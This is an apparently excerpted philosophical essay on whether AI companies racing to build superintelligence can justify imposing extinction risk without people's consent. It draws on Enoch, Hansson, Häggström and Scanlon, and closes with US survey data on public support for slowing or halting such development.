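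Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but most people in her place would. Suppose, though, that she is a Jehovah's Witness who would have refused. The doctors then have neither her actual nor her hypothetical consent, but if they couldn't have known her beliefs, they could still justify the transfusion to her, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets doctors save unconscious strangers whose wishes they don't know. If they found a signed refusal in her wallet, they could no longer justify it, since people have strong reason to want others to respect their known decisions about their own bodies.

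### The surgeon who does not ask

Now suppose a patient who is awake and able to decide has a 20 percent chance of dying from a heart defect, and an operation would cut that to 15 percent. Her surgeon, sure that she would benefit, sedates her for a minor test and operates without telling her. He has plainly wronged her, even though he improved her prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the consent requirement lets a single patient with no medical training veto some treatments, even against the will of many expert physicians.

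Contractualists can explain this without giving up their theory. Suppose a principle let surgeons operate on competent patients without asking, whenever they judged that surgery would improve the patient's prospects. Patients would have no protection against a surgeon who misjudged the odds or profited from operating. They also couldn't weigh considerations the surgeon doesn't know about, such as wanting to attend a daughter's wedding before taking any risk. A principle that required surgeons to ask would only require a conversation. Anyone, including a patient whose operation went well, could therefore reasonably reject the first principle.

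This undermines the fourth premise of the preemptive argument, that nobody can reasonably reject an act that improves their own prospects compared with the alternative. The operation is better for the patient than no operation, but the surgeon could also have asked her and operated if she agreed. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery has the same gap. An AI developer who wants to rely only on improving people's prospects has to show that asking them was impossible or would have burdened them too much.

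### Would everyone have agreed?

A developer who cannot ask eight billion people for their consent might say that they would all have agreed, since everyone prefers a 15 percent risk of death to a 20 percent one. Enoch describes two common objections to this kind of argument. One is that hypothetical consent is not consent at all, even of a weaker form. Similarly, if you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water here under other conditions.

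The other objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't justify anything by itself. The unconscious patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living and cares about people and projects. Those are already good reasons to give her blood, so her imagined agreement adds nothing. In the same way, if people would agree to the company's project because it lowers their risk, then the justification comes entirely from the lower risk, and the developer who appeals to their agreement is only repeating the claim about prospects.

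Enoch thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He distinguishes two things people want when they want autonomy. One is *non-alienation*, or living in keeping with their own deep commitments, and the other is *sovereignty*, or having the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can protect people against alienation but cannot give them sovereignty. So a developer who understood what people care about could claim to act in line with their values, but not to have let them decide.

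Even the claim about values is hard to make for everybody. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that philosophers have found no single rule for choosing under risk that everyone in a hypothetical agreement would adopt. If we imagine that they all use the same rule, the rule determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing. The lack of a shared rule matters little when a rival is certain to build, but if the company might be starting the race or speeding it up, cautious and bold people could reasonably give different answers.

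### What happens if everyone has a veto?

Hansson shows that requiring everyone's actual consent instead would fail in a complex society, because everyone could block everyone else. You could forbid anyone to drive in your town, because each car slightly raises your chance of being killed. Your neighbour could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke adds to her health risks. He calls the result "a society of stalemates".

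Hansson holds that we shouldn't call an arrangement informed consent if individuals cannot opt out, because some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. But if everyone may refuse, large projects stop. Häggström restates this dilemma for AI and agrees that medical rules for consent do not transfer well to projects that affect a whole society.

The veto works in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation normally affects only her own treatment, whereas a person who vetoed an AI system would decide for everyone. If only one person in a billion refused, about eight people worldwide would still refuse. A veto also couldn't settle what to do in a race, because someone who fears the careless rival more than the careful company could just as well veto the careful company's decision to stay out. If both choices expose everyone to danger, a rule that forbids imposing any risk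 without unanimous consent forbids both.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* credits Hansson with a principle meant to protect individuals without asking them. It allows us to expose a person to a risk only if that person receives a greater benefit. The principle would forbid flying over Jeb's farm for other people's convenience. But it would permit the secret heart operation, and also preemptive development whenever the company's figures were right. Guaranteeing each person a net benefit therefore protects them in a different way from giving them a say.

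### Majority consent

Häggström argued in 2025 that companies still need the public's "democratically legitimate collective consent", even though they cannot get each person's agreement. He wants election campaigns to centre on AI risk and voters to be well informed about it. He adds that people deserve this say even if there is no catastrophe, because success would also upend the labour market and transform every part of society. This point holds even if a company lowers the risk of extinction, as in the preemptive argument, because the company may still change how everyone lives.

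In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström makes the demand more concrete. He thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he says even he might find excessive. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people misunderstand their own interests and would want a rapid launch if they thought clearly. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people much longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

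Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, so even if they all voted for superintelligence, more than nine people in ten would have had no say. The elections Häggström proposed in 2025 would therefore have to take place in many countries to deliver the majority he asked for in 2026, and he names no procedure for counting it. A yes-or-no vote would also let a company choose what people vote on. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* defends a stronger "Participation Principle" for economic development, under which people who would bear the results of a risky decision must take part in making it. For AI, that might mean letting them choose among a ban, a licence with conditions and a public project.

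Contractualists cannot treat a majority's approval as each person's consent. If a billion people under flight paths had voted against flying and seven billion passengers had voted for it, Jeb could still object. But a contractualist can argue that nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring majority approval for projects that endanger everyone, because requiring unanimity would block such projects and requiring no approval would let whoever acts first decide for everyone. On that view, a developer must win majority approval and also justify the risk to each person.

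Carlsmith goes further in one respect. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that in an ideal world no single government or international project could either. He is less sure that this is feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence. He objects to the power itself, so his objection applies even to a company that estimates the risk correctly and uses its power well.

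### Is being denied a say a complaint?

Scanlon's own account of choice explains why people can object to having no say. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) argues that it matters whether a person had a choice under good enough conditions, even if they never consciously made one. He rejects the idea that a person's will has a basic power to make things permissible. Suppose a gym that is closing announces that it will give away whatever members leave in their lockers after 1 April, and a member who means to fetch his tennis racquet forgets. The owners may give it away because he had such a choice, though he never decided to give the racquet up.

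He identifies three kinds of reasons to want one's choices to affect what happens:

- **Instrumental.** Choosing makes it more likely that people get what they want or avoid what they fear, as when they order their own food.
- **Representational.** Some results mean more when they express a person's own preferences, as a gift does.
- **Symbolic.** Being shut out of a decision that people normally make for themselves marks a person as less than competent, as when a mother insists on choosing her teenager's clothes.

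All three apply to superintelligence. People who can stop a company have some protection against its mistakes and its interest in pressing ahead. Hansson notes that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. People might also want a decision that could end or remake human life to reflect their own values. And if a few executives make that decision for eight billion people, they treat the adults much as the mother treats her teenager.

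Scanlon also thinks that having a choice can weaken a person's complaint about danger. In his hazardous waste case, the warning lets residents protect themselves by staying indoors, but people have no similar way to protect themselves from human extinction. When an AI company publishes a report about its risks, readers can act on the warning only by influencing what the company or the government does. If they have no way to do that, the report gives them no choice about the danger.

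But one vote among billions on superintelligence gives a person almost no protection, by the measure Voorhoeve proposes in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*. He argues that Scanlon looks too much at what opportunities do for people in general. Voorhoeve would instead assess a person's options by the outcomes they could reach and how well placed they are to reach the good ones. In his example, officials can either send everyone a standard warning, which will tempt Curious to visit a dangerous site, or print vivid warnings that would deter her but would never reach Walker, who will go there on his daily stroll. Scanlon's view favours the standard warning because warnings generally help people. Voorhoeve also prefers it, but denies that this is the reason, since the warning doesn't help Curious.

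The better argument for a vote is that people need protection as a group. A rule requiring companies to win public approval constrains them whether or not any one vote is decisive, just as a law against unsafe drugs protects patients who never read it. Each person has reason to want that rule. The symbolic reason for having a vote also doesn't depend on casting the deciding one.

Scanlon also explains why consent should take a stricter form when the stakes are higher. He thinks that when someone might give up something very large, such as most of their property, an explicit and conscious decision may be the only adequate protection. If clicking "Agree" on a software update cannot sign away half a person's income, using a chatbot cannot count as accepting a risk of extinction. But he also counts the burden that obtaining consent puts on others, so the gym's owner need only go to limited trouble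 before throwing out old shoes.

### When the rival does not ask either

Suppose the company's system would cut everyone's risk from 20 percent to 15, but the company would build it without asking them. If the company stays out, people face the 20 percent risk and still have no say, because the rival didn't ask either. So a person who objected to the company's building only because nobody asked would be demanding a higher risk without gaining any control.

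Even if people can't object to an AI company's decision to build, they can object if it does nothing to help them get a say when it could have. Imagine that a careless surgeon is about to operate on a conscious patient without her permission, and a careful colleague can take over. The colleague's greater skill is a reason to step in, but not a reason to ignore the patient, who could say whether she wants the colleague to operate or to help her leave the hospital. Similarly, an AI company in a race can support a law that would bind it and its rival, publish what voters would need to know, and promise to stop if a legitimate public decision went against it.

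Asking may also make people safer. Suppose that seeking public approval takes time, so that if the public agrees, the risk is 16 percent instead of 15. But the debate might also lead to a law that stops both Alpha and Beta from building, which would cut the risk to 2 percent. Asking first then lowers the expected risk if the chance of such a law is above one in fourteen, or about 7 percent.

The hard case is when the public votes against the company building but has no power over its rival. If the company obeys, everyone's risk stays at 20 percent. The law lets a patient refuse an operation that would help her when the refusal endangers only her. Here the majority's refusal also affects people who wanted the company to build, leaving their risk 5 points higher than if it had. They have a serious complaint, which a contractualist can't dismiss just because they lost a vote. But if the company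 overrode the vote, it would be judging a dispute in which it has billions of dollars at stake. It should obey and keep making its case to the public, unless the evidence for the benefit is far stronger than any developer has so far produced.

### No time to ask, and nobody to ask

Developers can answer that the matter is too urgent to ask everyone first. Enoch adapts an example from John Stuart Mill in which someone is about to step onto an unstable bridge. You share no language with him and the interpreter has not arrived, so you hold him back. You seem justified even though he hasn't consented and is resisting. But the justification lasts only until the interpreter has explained the danger, and then you have to let him decide.

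AI companies have had time to ask people whether they accept the risk. In 2023, according to Häggström, Altman spoke repeatedly of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and both signed an open letter on extinction risk. More than three years later, they can hardly say that the danger surprised them. They also helped create the race that they might blame for leaving them no time since then.

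Häggström describes an earlier case in which a few people accepted a risk on behalf of everyone. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped to launch the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the project carried on after that reason to hurry had gone.

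Developers can also say that the world has no procedure for deciding such things together. That is true, and nobody can fairly blame a company for not holding a world referendum, but this excuses developers only from doing what is impossible. National parliaments can pass licensing laws, governments can negotiate treaties, and randomly chosen panels of citizens can study the evidence and report. Some of these would involve only a fraction of humanity, but a company that has consulted some people can justify itself to the rest better than one that has consulted nobody. A company that claims to act on people's behalf because it can't ask them all should also pay attention to what they say when someone does ask.

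### What surveys show

Häggström believes that, at least in the West, a silent majority supports slowing the race to superintelligence. A survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Future of Life Institute ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, supports him as far as the United States is concerned. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that participants first read short descriptions of the key terms. The main results were:

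| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| Nobody should develop "expert-level" AI under current conditions | 57% |
| Developers should build advanced AI "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Development should be "slow, heavily regulated" | 73% |
| Developers should pause immediately until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |

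Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the first figure into 30 percent who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 percent who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. So more people would accept superhuman AI under conditions than reject it outright. Together, the two groups are nearly thirteen times as large as the group that wants fast development.

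The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, which is a reason to read its summary carefully. It published the survey alongside a statement that called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5 percent who wanted speed. But only 64 percent supported a halt, so about 31 percent supported neither speed nor a halt, and may have been undecided or content with something in between.

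The answers also depend on the wording. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 37 percent must have favoured both slow, regulated development and an immediate pause. The two are compatible if the pause comes first, but a government following the survey would have to decide how long the pause should last and what would count as proof.

The institute cites other American polls from 2025 which suggest that the worry isn't a product of its questions. YouGov found in March that 37 percent of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and Pew Research found in April that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The institute's respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to decide the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a close second. They trusted AI companies much less.

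Someone can want nobody to build superintelligence and still prefer a careful builder to a careless one, so these results do not refute the preemptive argument. But most respondents wanted the race to stop, which counts against a company's claim that the public would approve of its decision to race. To learn whether people would accept its part in a race it could not stop, a company would have to tell them the estimated risk with and without its participation, say who made the estimates, and offer a joint halt as one of the answers. It could ask representative samples in every large country for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training a model.
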